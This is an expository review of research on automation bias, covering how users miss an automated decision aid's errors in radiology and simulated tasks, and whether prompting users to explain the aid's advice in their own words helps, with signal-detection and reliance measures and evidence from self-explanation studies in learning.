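# Asking people to explain an automated aid's advice: effects on understanding and catching its errors

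## What it means to explain an automated aid's advice

An automated decision aid is a system that recommends a decision, which a person then accepts or rejects. Radiologists use such aids to read scans, control-room operators to diagnose faults, and pilots to deal with ice on the wings. The person is there partly to catch the aid's mistakes, but often misses them. Having users explain the aid's advice in their own words before they act on it might help. Whether it could depends on what goes wrong when someone accepts bad advice, which an experiment with mammograms begins to show.

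Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign a BI-RADS category, the standard label that helps doctors decide on the next step in care, to each of 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had fixed them in advance. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

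| Readers | Number of readers | Correct ratings when the aid was right | Correct ratings when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 misleading cases, an inexperienced reader got two or three right on average and a very experienced reader five or six. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. It lists the most experienced group's average experience as more than 15 years, while *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, an article in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, lists about 11 years of reading mammograms for the same group and five months for the least experienced.

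The radiologists always read with the aid, so the drop in the table is the difference between cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice. We don't know how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings did not affect any patient's care. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be swayed, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

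*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller experiment that includes the missing comparison, as its nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers completely here and only partly in the mammography study, though 30 readings per group is a small sample for drawing that contrast.

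### The errors people make with an aid

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include handing a decision to an AI system that should not make it. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) links it to moments when a user's trust in the aid is low. Any test of a remedy has to measure both, because a prompt that simply made people suspicious of everything would reduce overreliance but also lead them to reject good advice.

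Two older terms come from research on people who supervise machines. Complacency means monitoring and checking an automated system too little. Automation bias means relying on the aid's advice instead of properly examining the available information. The two overlap, since someone who follows advice without checking it behaves just like a complacent monitor, as Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) point out in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Someone who checks and sees that the evidence contradicts the aid, but still follows the aid, has a decision bias in the strict sense.

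Researchers also classify the resulting mistakes by what the aid did. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as the radiologists did on the 12 misleading mammograms. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers went through 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The test set deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures too are a poor guide to everyday rates.

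Asking users to explain the aid's advice applies mainly to commission errors. When the aid fails to flag a tumour, the user has nothing to explain, unless the designers also ask for an explanation each time the aid finds nothing, which in screening would mean nearly every image.

### Explaining, being told, justifying, and deciding first

A self-explanation is a user's explanation, in their own words, of why something is so or why the aid advised what it did. The idea comes from research on learning. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of that research, defines it as a process in which learners "generate inferences about causal connections or conceptual relationships". Because the definition requires inference, a user who only paraphrases the aid's recommendation has not yet explained it.

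Self-explanation in its original sense does not have to be spoken or written down. *Analyzing Self-Explanations in Mathematics* distinguishes it for this reason from explaining to somebody else, which is communication and has to fit what the listener knows. The distinction is less clear when an interface collects written explanations, because users may reasonably suspect that a supervisor will read them.

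A person using an automated aid can explain either the case or the aid's advice. *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning* describes the first kind of explanation in medical teaching, where students explain to themselves the mechanisms behind a patient's signs and symptoms. A user can do this well without considering the aid at all. To explain the advice, the user has to work out how someone or something could get from the evidence to the recommendation.

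Several other interface steps look similar and do different things. Take an invented case. A mammogram shows an oval mass with a smooth margin and coarse, popcorn-like calcifications, the typical look of a harmless fibroadenoma. The right category is 2, benign. The aid suggests category 4, suspicious. Here is what the radiologist might see on screen:

- Self-explanation: "The aid suggests category 4. Explain in your own words what in this image could lead to that suggestion, and why."
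- Supplied explanation: "Category 4. The mass contains calcifications, which can be a sign of cancer." The radiologist reads this and writes nothing.
- Justifying one's own decision: "You have entered category 4. Give your reasons."
- Deciding before seeing the advice: "Enter your category. The aid's suggestion will appear once you have confirmed it."

When users are given an explanation, the aid or its designer has already connected the evidence to the advice, and users only have to find the result plausible. The interface in the mammography experiment offered something like a supplied explanation, a heatmap that could be laid over the image, but readers still followed the wrong suggestions.

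A request for justification asks the user to defend a choice, which the user can do without thinking about the aid at all ("calcifications, better safe than sorry"). It usually comes after the decision. Research on learning also distinguishes explanation from justification. The summary of Bisra's meta-analysis in Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists prompts to explain, prompts to justify, and prompts to justify something for another person as separate types.

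Deciding first is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before taking advice. The radiologist chooses a category before the aid can influence her, without having to give reasons. When the aid's suggestion appears, she can easily see whether it differs from her own choice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides existing remedies for overreliance into those that get users to weigh the evidence themselves, such as cognitive forcing, and those that provide explanations to help users understand the system. Self-explanation combines the two, since it aims to improve users' understanding of the system by making them do the thinking. Designers can also combine several steps, for instance by asking for a decision, then showing the advice, then asking for an explanation. That may be sensible design, but if the combination works,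 the result won't show which step was responsible.

### How explaining could lead to catching errors

The case for self-explanation can be put as a chain:

1. To explain the advice, the user has to look at the evidence and connect it to the recommendation.
2. Trying to connect them shows the user where they do not fit, or where the user does not understand the case.
3. Over many cases the user builds up a picture of when and why the aid fails.
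4. When a case of that sort comes up again, the user rejects the advice.

A user who notices that a piece of advice doesn't fit the case can reject it without understanding how the aid works in general. So explaining the advice might help people catch errors without teaching them much about the aid. It might also teach them to describe the aid's weaknesses well, yet leave them still accepting its errors.

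The early part of the chain has some backing from research on learning. According to *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, explaining to oneself helps learners tie new information to what they know, notice gaps in their understanding and attend to the structure of an example. But a worked example is a correct solution, and a learner who finds good reasons for it ends up closer to the truth. A radiologist who finds good reasons for category 4 on the fibroadenoma ends up further away. The same prompt could produce either of these answers:

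- "It probably reacted to the calcifications. But they are coarse and the margin is smooth, so I don't see how you get to 4."
- "There is a mass with calcifications, which is suspicious."

Both are self-explanations, but only the first catches the error. No controlled experiment seems to have tested the full process, from explaining an aid's advice to catching its errors, by comparing users who explain the advice freely with users who spend the same time on the same cases without explaining. The evidence for each step therefore comes from other research, and any step could fail.

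Asking people to explain an aid's advice may not make them go back to the evidence. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a theory that overreliance is a rational choice, because checking the aid takes time and effort, and users skip it when that effort outweighs the risk of being wrong. The theory concerns explanations that the aid supplies, but it extends easily to explanations that users must write, since the easiest way to fill in a compulsory text box is to restate the advice in a bland sentence.

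Looking at the evidence may not be enough either. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. Instrument readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers could record which ones each student checked. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been.

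Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at, a pattern the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower.

There were only eleven errors, but they suggest specific ways in which explaining might or might not help. The six people who checked too little would have needed a prompt that got them to open the readings they had missed. The four who looked at the display but misperceived it might have caught the problem if they had had to write down the nitrogen value while looking at it. If they had written from memory, three of them would presumably have given a fluent explanation based on a number the display never showed.

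Noticing a gap in one's understanding is a separate skill. Psychologists call it metacognitive monitoring, which means judging how good one's own understanding or decision is. A radiologist who feels unsure about just those mammograms she goes on to get wrong is monitoring accurately, even if her overall confidence is low. The inexperienced readers in the mammography study gave the aid's accuracy a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, Diagnostic Imaging reports. That may be part of why they deferred to the aid, but an overall rating cannot show whether they knew which of their answers were likely to be wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) looks at the opposite error, people overrating their own competence, and treats it too as an obstacle to using an AI system well. *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* argues that explaining prompts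 students to check whether they have understood everything, which may make their monitoring more accurate. But people who can explain something fluently may feel they understand it even when their explanation is wrong.

Learning how the aid fails also takes memory. People remember material better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it, which is known as the generation effect. A radiologist who has worked out and written down that the aid overrates coarse calcifications should therefore remember it better than one who read the same sentence in a manual. *Creating visual explanations improves learning* gives a related reason to expect a benefit, which is that producing an explanation resembles taking a test in that the writer may have to retrieve the material and put it together. But a wrong theory of the aid, once written down, may be remembered just as well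 as a correct one.

The user also needs something to learn from. In the mammography experiment, explaining the first ten mammograms, however carefully, would have taught a reader nothing about how the aid fails, because it had not failed yet. Among the engineering students, 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail at the start. Neither group had been asked to explain anything. If a prompt to explain only works when users find out afterwards whether the advice was right, that feedback may account for much of the benefit. Explaining an aid's advice is also difficult because such systems can rely on spurious shortcuts picked up from their training data, as Sánchez notes. A radiologist's sensible medical account of why the aid gave a 4 may therefore have little to do with the actual reason.

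Finally, people sometimes see that the advice is wrong and follow it anyway. One of the eleven students could report every contradictory reading but gave no clear reason for his decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found similar behaviour in a simulation with radiology residents. The residents rated breast images and chose how to manage the patient, while an AI gave a misleading estimate of risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. Asking the residents to explain the image would have done little in that 19.4% of cases, because they had already categorised it correctly. For explaining to help, they would have had to explain how they got from the image to the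 management decision.

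## Measuring error detection, comprehension and monitoring

If people who explain the advice reject more of the wrong advice, explaining may have helped them tell wrong advice from right, or it may have made them more likely to reject any advice. Psychologists can separate these possibilities using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements about uncertain evidence.

### Sensitivity and response bias

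Treat each decision as an answer to the question "Is the aid wrong here?", where rejecting the advice means yes and accepting it means no. Two proportions then describe what the user does:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of wrong recommendations that the user rejects.
- F, the false-rejection rate, is the share of correct recommendations that the user rejects.

Overreliance is 1 − H, and underreliance is F. Names vary between papers. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls a hit a "corrective override" and a false rejection a "detrimental override".

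The theory assumes that each case leaves the user with some amount of doubt about the advice. Wrong advice raises more doubt on average, but there is overlap, since some wrong advice looks convincing and some correct advice looks odd. The user rejects the advice whenever the doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average doubt about wrong advice and the average doubt about correct advice, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct advice, both can be worked out from H and F:

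d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.05) is −1.64 and z(0.95) is 1.64. A d' of 0 means the user rejects wrong and correct advice equally often. A positive c means the user is reluctant to reject advice, and a negative c means the user rejects it readily. Some researchers count accepting correct advice as the hit, as in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c means a bias towards agreeing with the automation.

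In a hypothetical experiment, users make 200 two-choice decisions with an aid that is 80% accurate, so it gives correct advice 160 times and wrong advice 40 times. Each user works once without explaining the advice and once with a prompt to explain it before deciding.

| Invented results for one user | Without explaining | With explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections of wrong advice (out of 40) | 12 | 24 |
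| Rejections of correct advice (out of 160) | 8 | 24 |
| H | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| d' | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| c | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| Correct decisions (out of 200) | 164 (82%) | 160 (80%) |

When the user explains the advice, they catch twice as many errors but make four more wrong decisions. Sensitivity (d') rises only a little, while bias (c) changes more, which means the user has mostly become readier to reject any advice, right or wrong. The rise in sensitivity would have improved accuracy on its own, but the shift in bias more than cancelled that gain. If c had stayed at 1.08 while d' rose to 1.29, the user would have rejected about 33% of the wrong advice and 4% of the correct advice, and 83% of the decisions would have been right.

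With only 40 wrong recommendations, the standard error of one user's d' is about 0.25, which is larger than the gain of 0.17, so researchers would need many users to tell the gain from chance. d' also has no finite value for users who reject all or none of the wrong advice, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials of that type.

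Decisions about whom to exclude can affect results as much as the choice of formula. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students sort shapes, in some sessions with an aid that was right 82% of the time. They excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when this aid was wrong, judging that they were not engaging with the task. Those students may have been disengaged, but very overreliant users would behave the same way. In a test of self-explanation, the same rule could remove the people the prompt was meant to help. If it removed more of them from the control group, the prompt would look less useful than it was.

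The meaning of d' and c depends on what a paper treats as the "signal", and many experiments apply signal detection theory to the task rather than to the advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation. People who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, so their c was lower. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, so a study that reported only those measures would have missed this change. Because the signal was the theme, c doesn't directly measure how ready people were to say the aid was wrong.

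### When extra rejections pay off

Let r be the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its advice is correct. In those cases the user makes the right decision by accepting, which happens with probability 1 − F. In the remaining cases the advice is wrong, and in a two-choice task a user who rejects it is left with the right answer. Adding the two gives the accuracy of the user and the aid together:

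team accuracy = r(1 − F) + (1 − r)H

Now suppose that explaining raises H by ΔH and F by ΔF. Team accuracy changes by (1 − r)ΔH − rΔF, which is a gain only if

ΔH / ΔF > r / (1 − r)

In the invented experiment, explaining raises H by 0.30 and F by 0.10, a ratio of 3. For accuracy to improve, the ratio has to exceed 4 at 80% reliability and 49 at 98% reliability, so accuracy falls in both cases. At 98% reliability, the same user would go from 93.7% correct without explaining to 84.5% with it, and a 0.30 rise in H would raise accuracy only if F rose by less than about 0.006.

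This creates a problem for laboratory studies. With a 98% reliable aid, 200 cases contain only four errors, so researchers usually make the aid worse than it would be in practice, as Dratsch and colleagues did when they made it wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. At that 70% reliability the break-even ratio is only 2.3. With the H and F of the invented user, explaining would raise accuracy from 75.5% to 77.5%. A prompt could therefore pass its test in the laboratory and cost accuracy in a clinic, even if it affected H and F in exactly the same way in both places. (In practice H and F would probably change too, because people adjust to how often an aid fails.)

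The formula also implies that a user does better than the aid alone if and only if H/F exceeds r/(1 − r), which is 4 in the invented example. Without explaining, the user's ratio is 6, so the user does better than the aid. With explaining, the ratio is exactly 4, and the user gets 80% right, the same as by accepting all the advice.

Real people often do worse than that. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments in which a total of 113 participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid they knew was right 93% of the time. The aid raised their d', a measure of how well they told orange from blue, by about 0.54. But with the aid they chose correctly only about 90% of the time, less than if they had copied it on every image.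 By the formula, they rejected correct advice too often for the number of errors they caught.

Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements. d' would have been about 1.0 higher under the best possible model, which weights each judgement by its reliability, and 0.29 higher under a much simpler model in which the team always uses the judgement of whichever partner is better at the task. The observed d' was closest to that predicted by a model in which people defer to the aid at random on 93% of trials, but the participants deferred far less often than that.

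Two more flexible models fitted the data about equally well. In one, a participant who has been told "orange" needs less evidence than usual to answer orange, but still requires more than they should, given how reliable the aid is. In the other, participants who disagree with the aid defer to it at random, with a probability that varies widely from person to person. Bartlett and McCarley think the first is more plausible. The difference matters for self-explanation. If the first model is right, people use the evidence to decide when to reject the aid's advice but give the aid too little weight, so a prompt that made them more sceptical would make their results worse. If the second is right, they do not use the evidence to make that decision.

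In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. They could have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low. Yet they did no better than participants who saw only "blue" or "orange", so they seem to have ignored the number. Asking them to explain the advice might have made them pay attention to it, but none of the experiments asked for explanations.

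Overall accuracy can also hide large differences in error detection. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, used the same mix of 160 correct and 40 wrong recommendations as the invented experiment, in a simulated military task. Two groups of 50 people, selected by genotype, got 90.8% and 90.6% right when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, one group got 86.5% right and the other 75.4%. That 11-point gap shrinks to 2.3 points in overall accuracy, 89.9% against 87.6%, because only a fifth of the trials had wrong advice. As the researchers say, the genetic finding needs replication in a larger sample, but the gap would shrink in the same way however the two groups were chosen.

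So far the formula has treated all errors as equally bad. Let A be the cost of accepting wrong advice and B the cost of rejecting correct advice. Explaining then pays off if

ΔH / ΔF > [r / (1 − r)] × [B / A]

If accepting wrong advice is twice as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the break-even ratio at 80% reliability drops from 4 to 2. The invented user's ratio of 3 exceeds this, so explaining reduces total harm. Without explaining, the user accepts 28 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 correct ones, for a total harm of 64 units. With explaining, the user accepts 16 and rejects 24, for a total of 56. At 98% reliability, explaining would reduce this user's total harm only if accepting wrong advice were more than 16 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. In a clinic, the harm also depends on the direction of the error. Accepting a wrong "suspicious" may lead to an unnecessary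 biopsy, while accepting a wrong "benign" may delay treatment for cancer, so researchers should report H and F separately for "suspicious" and "benign" advice. Explaining also takes users time in every case, including those in which the aid is right.

The formulas also need adjusting when there are more than two options, because a user can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer. The (1 − r)H term must then be multiplied by the share of those rejections that end in the right answer. Sometimes users neither accept nor reject advice outright. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) placed treatments on a grid of fluid volume and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians often chose a treatment next to one the AI had mentioned, depending on how good the advice was. This helped preserve the quality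 of their decisions when the advice was poor. Scoring each choice as acceptance or rejection would miss the AI's influence on these choices.

### Asking for a decision before the advice

H and F don't show whether a user who accepts correct advice judged it well or would have chosen the same answer anyway. Many researchers therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice, then look only at cases where the two differ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's.

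Two measures of this type have become common:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the user's first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. It is the share of them in which the user switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the user's first answer was correct and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the user keeps the first answer.

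In a two-choice task, RSR is H and RAIR is 1 − F for the cases where user and aid disagree at first. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports these rates across ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right. These pooled rates give a d' of only about 0.4. People mostly kept their first answer, so they could reject a lot of wrong advice without detecting that it was wrong.

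Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Ten used RAIR, 13 reported overreliance, and only 8 reported underreliance. A study that reports only overreliance gives half of what the break-even condition requires. Definitions of overreliance also differ. *Adjust for Trust* defines it as the share of cases in which users switch to a wrong recommendation, out of all cases where they initially disagreed with a wrong recommendation. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same switches by all initial disagreements, including those where the aid was right. If a user initially disagrees with the aid 100 times, the aid is wrong in 20 of those cases, and the user switches to its answer in 10 of the 20, overreliance is 50% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

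A more serious problem for research on self-explanation is that in 20 of the 22 experiments, people decided before they saw the advice. Deciding first is a form of cognitive forcing, so the measurement is itself a remedy for overreliance. If everyone in an experiment decides first and half of them then explain the advice, the comparison shows only what explaining adds to deciding first, not what it would do for users who see the advice immediately, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment did. To find that out, researchers would have to show the advice at once and use H and F. They might also have a separate group judge the same cases without the aid, to show how often people would have been right anyway.

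### Testing whether users understand the aid

Users can catch an aid's errors without understanding the aid, so comprehension needs separate tests. The most direct is to show users new cases without the advice and ask what the aid will recommend. Users who can solve the cases themselves and expect the aid always to be right will predict most of its recommendations without knowing its weaknesses. Researchers should therefore examine predictions for cases where the aid is wrong. A radiologist who has learned that an aid treats coarse calcifications as more suspicious than they are should predict "suspicious" for a fibroadenoma that has them, even if she considers it benign. She should not predict the same mistake for benign masses without calcifications.

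Researchers can also ask users to name the causes of the aid's failures. To mark the answers, they need to know the real causes, which is easiest if they planted the fault themselves. Markers should not know who wrote each answer, and should give no credit for good prose. Even then, users who explained the advice may do better than the control group only because they have practised writing this sort of answer, so it is safer to combine this test with one that involves no writing, such as predicting the aid's output.

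Testing users after removing the aid measures how well they can do the task alone, not how well they understand the aid. Explaining the aid's advice might teach a radiologist a lot about calcifications but nothing about the aid. She would then read images better without it, and would probably catch more of its errors too. To check whether she had learned about this particular aid, researchers could give her another that is equally reliable but has a different fault. If her advantage disappears, she had learned the first aid's weakness. If it remains, she has probably become a better reader or more careful in general. Tests without the aid can still show whether relying on it has eroded people's skills, which Raees and Papangelis say studies rarely measure.

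### Confidence

Metacognitive monitoring also has two aspects that researchers have to measure separately. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated user is right on 80% of the decisions they make with 80% confidence. The other aspect is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. A common measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

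For catching errors, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones matters more than how well calibrated it is. Suppose two radiologists are each right on 80% of cases. The first always says she is "80% sure", which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which scans need a second look. The second says "60% sure" whenever she is right and "40% sure" whenever she is wrong. She is badly calibrated, because her confidence is too low when she is right and too high when she is wrong, but a colleague could find all her errors by checking the cases she rated 40%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly argues that a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence scores are a better guide to when it is right.

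The timing and wording of a confidence question affect what it measures. Users asked after seeing the advice may simply be more confident when the aid agrees with them. If the aid is reliable, their confidence would then separate right decisions from wrong ones fairly well, even if they had no insight into their own understanding. Asking how likely the *advice* is to be wrong comes closer to measuring error detection. It also shows whether a user doubted wrong advice but accepted it anyway, which can't be determined from acceptances and rejections alone. People who are better at a task also tend to get higher separation scores, so if explaining improves accuracy, a higher score does not prove that monitoring improved too.

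### Ratings of trust and understanding

Researchers often ask users how much they trust the aid or how well they understand it. These ratings are easy to collect, but they can't replace the measures above. Suppose two users each accept 160 of 200 recommendations from an aid that is 80% reliable. One rejects exactly the 40 wrong recommendations, while the other rejects 40 at random and catches only about eight errors. Both could give the aid the same trust rating. At best, a rating of general trust indicates how readily someone accepts advice, which is closer to response bias than to sensitivity.

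Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants could click a button to check a recommendation before deciding, and those who trusted the aid more checked less, with a correlation of −0.64. But people who check less don't necessarily miss more errors, and trust may not predict how many they miss. According to Zhang and colleagues, Merritt and colleagues tracked how people adjusted their trust in an aid and their estimates of its reliability as its actual reliability changed, and found no evidence that these adjustments predicted how well people identified the aid's failures.

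Researchers study understanding less often. Raees and Papangelis found that four of the 22 experiments they reviewed measured it, and they list it among the subjective measures, alongside satisfaction and enjoyment. A user who says "I understand how the aid works" reports only a feeling. The rating becomes informative when the same user also predicts the aid's output on new cases, because researchers can then check whether the users who claim to understand the aid are the ones who know where it fails.

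## Explaining and generating in learning experiments

Most of the evidence that explaining helps people comes from research on learning. In these experiments, people studied word pairs, textbook passages or physics problems, and had no advice to accept or reject. The results are still relevant to the early steps from explaining to catching errors, and to whether users will remember what they work out about an aid.

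### Producing a word or reading it

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) asked whether people remember a word better when they produce it themselves. People choosing their own words might pick ones that are easy to remember, so the researchers gave students a rule, a cue word and a first letter that left one likely answer. With the rule "synonym", the card "rapid–f" leads to "fast". Students in the comparison condition read the complete pair, "rapid–fast". Everyone said both words aloud once, so the conditions differed only in whether students produced the second word or read it.

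In the first experiment, 24 students each went through 100 word pairs. Half the students generated the second word of each pair and half read it. They then tried to pick each second word out of three. The students who had generated the words recognised more of them, and were more confident when they chose correctly. The same advantage appeared in four more experiments, including in tests of recall, though it was not always large. In the fifth experiment, students repeatedly studied rhyming pairs and then recalled one word of each pair with the other as a hint. They recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

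Bertsch and colleagues (2007) later pooled 86 studies of the generation effect and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations for generating over reading. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who generates does better than about 66% of those who read. But Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found signs that the effect looks bigger when the same people generate some items and read others, partly because they don't pay equal attention to both. An experiment in which users explained only every second recommendation could exaggerate the benefit of explaining in the same way, since users might neglect the others.

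The word-pair experiments provide only limited evidence about automated aids. In the third experiment, students were better at recognising the words they had generated but no better at recognising the cue words, although they had needed the cues to find the answers. The fifth experiment left it unclear whether the same is true of recall. A radiologist who writes an explanation may therefore remember the explanation well without remembering the mammogram any better. Slamecka and Graf also did not score word pairs for which a student had produced the wrong word, so their recognition results don't cover memory for people's own mistakes. And the students already knew what "fast" means, so they had to remember that it was on the list but did not have to understand anything new.

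### Explaining a textbook line by line

*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) used material that people have to understand. Chi's group had previously watched eight college students work through physics examples. The four who later solved more problems had given about 15 explanations per example, and the other four about 3. Explaining may have helped them, or better students may explain more. To test whether explaining helps, the 1994 study prompted some pupils to explain and compared them with pupils who got no prompts.

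Twenty-four eighth-graders who had never taken a biology course read 101 sentences about the circulatory system from a high-school textbook. Fourteen explained what each sentence meant after reading it, while the other ten read the passage twice. One pupil read that the septum divides the heart into two sides, which pump blood to the lungs and to the rest of the body. She commented, "So the septum is a divider so that the blood doesn't get mixed up." She had inferred that the septum keeps the blood from mixing. The researchers counted only additions like this as self-explanations, not paraphrases.

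The pupils who explained improved by 32 percentage points from a test before the reading to one afterwards, and the others improved by 22. On the harder questions, which required inferences or everyday knowledge, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The researchers also inferred from each pupil's answers and drawings how the pupil thought blood flows. Eight of the 14 pupils who explained finished with a fully correct picture, in which blood passes through the heart once on its way to the lungs and again on its way to the body. Excluding one pupil who had it right from the start, 2 of the 9 pupils in the control group did.

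The pupils who explained most seem to have gained most. The researchers compared four prompted pupils who gave many explanations (87 on average) with four who gave few (29). On the harder questions, the pupils who explained more improved by 33 points and the others by 17. Scores on a standard school achievement test made little difference, as the five prompted pupils with the highest scores and the five with the lowest each gained about 30 points. But the pupils chose how much to explain, so this comparison has the same weakness as the physics study.

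The comparison between the prompted pupils and the control group also has problems. The control group read twice to even out the study time, but the prompted pupils still took 2 hours and 5 minutes on average, against 1 hour and 6 minutes. Some pupils also spread the reading over two sessions at least a week apart, which can help memory whatever people do in each session.

Besides asking the prompted pupils for explanations, the researcher also asked them at 22 points in the text what a particular part of the circulatory system was for. The textbook gave no answer for half of these parts, and many of the harder test questions depended on knowing functions like these. Some of the advantage may therefore come from directing the pupils' attention to what mattered. An interface could similarly prompt a radiologist with "What can you infer from the smooth margin?" instead of "Explain this advice",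 but whoever wrote that question would already have to know that the margin is important.

### Average effects, time and types of prompt

The meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues covers 64 studies from 1993 to 2013 with 5,917 learners. Clearing House Unterricht reports that learners prompted to explain had an average advantage of 0.55 standard deviations over those without prompts. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of learners without prompts.

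The advantage was 0.67 when the other learners received no additional explanation and 0.35 when the teacher or the software gave them one. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from having an explanation at all, whoever produces it. The 0.35 figure is the better guide to what self-explanation adds, although the explanations supplied in these studies were of correct material.

Time on task probably matters too. The advantage was 0.72 in studies where explaining took longer than the alternative activity and 0.41 where both took about the same time. This difference could be due to chance, and most studies did not report how long each group took. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, another meta-analysis, found that the benefit right after a lesson did not depend on whether researchers had controlled for time, so extra time is unlikely to account for the whole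 effect. It is still a serious alternative explanation for any benefit of explaining an aid's advice, because a radiologist could use the same time to look at the scan again.

The type of prompt also made a difference. The effect sizes below come from Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023). The table leaves out mixed and miscellaneous prompts, and one type that only one study used.

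| What the prompt asked learners to do | Average advantage (standard deviations) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Define a concept or elaborate its meaning | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain a part of the material, such as a paragraph | 0.68 | 12 |
| Give reasons for someone else's choice or decision | 0.43 | 8 |
| Give reasons for a choice or decision of their own | 0.42 | 20 |
| Explain their own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |

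Explaining an aid's advice is most like giving reasons for someone else's decision, which had about half the effect of elaborating a concept. But this ranking is uncertain, because when Bisra and colleagues compared the types in pairs, only the first and last of those in the table differed reliably.

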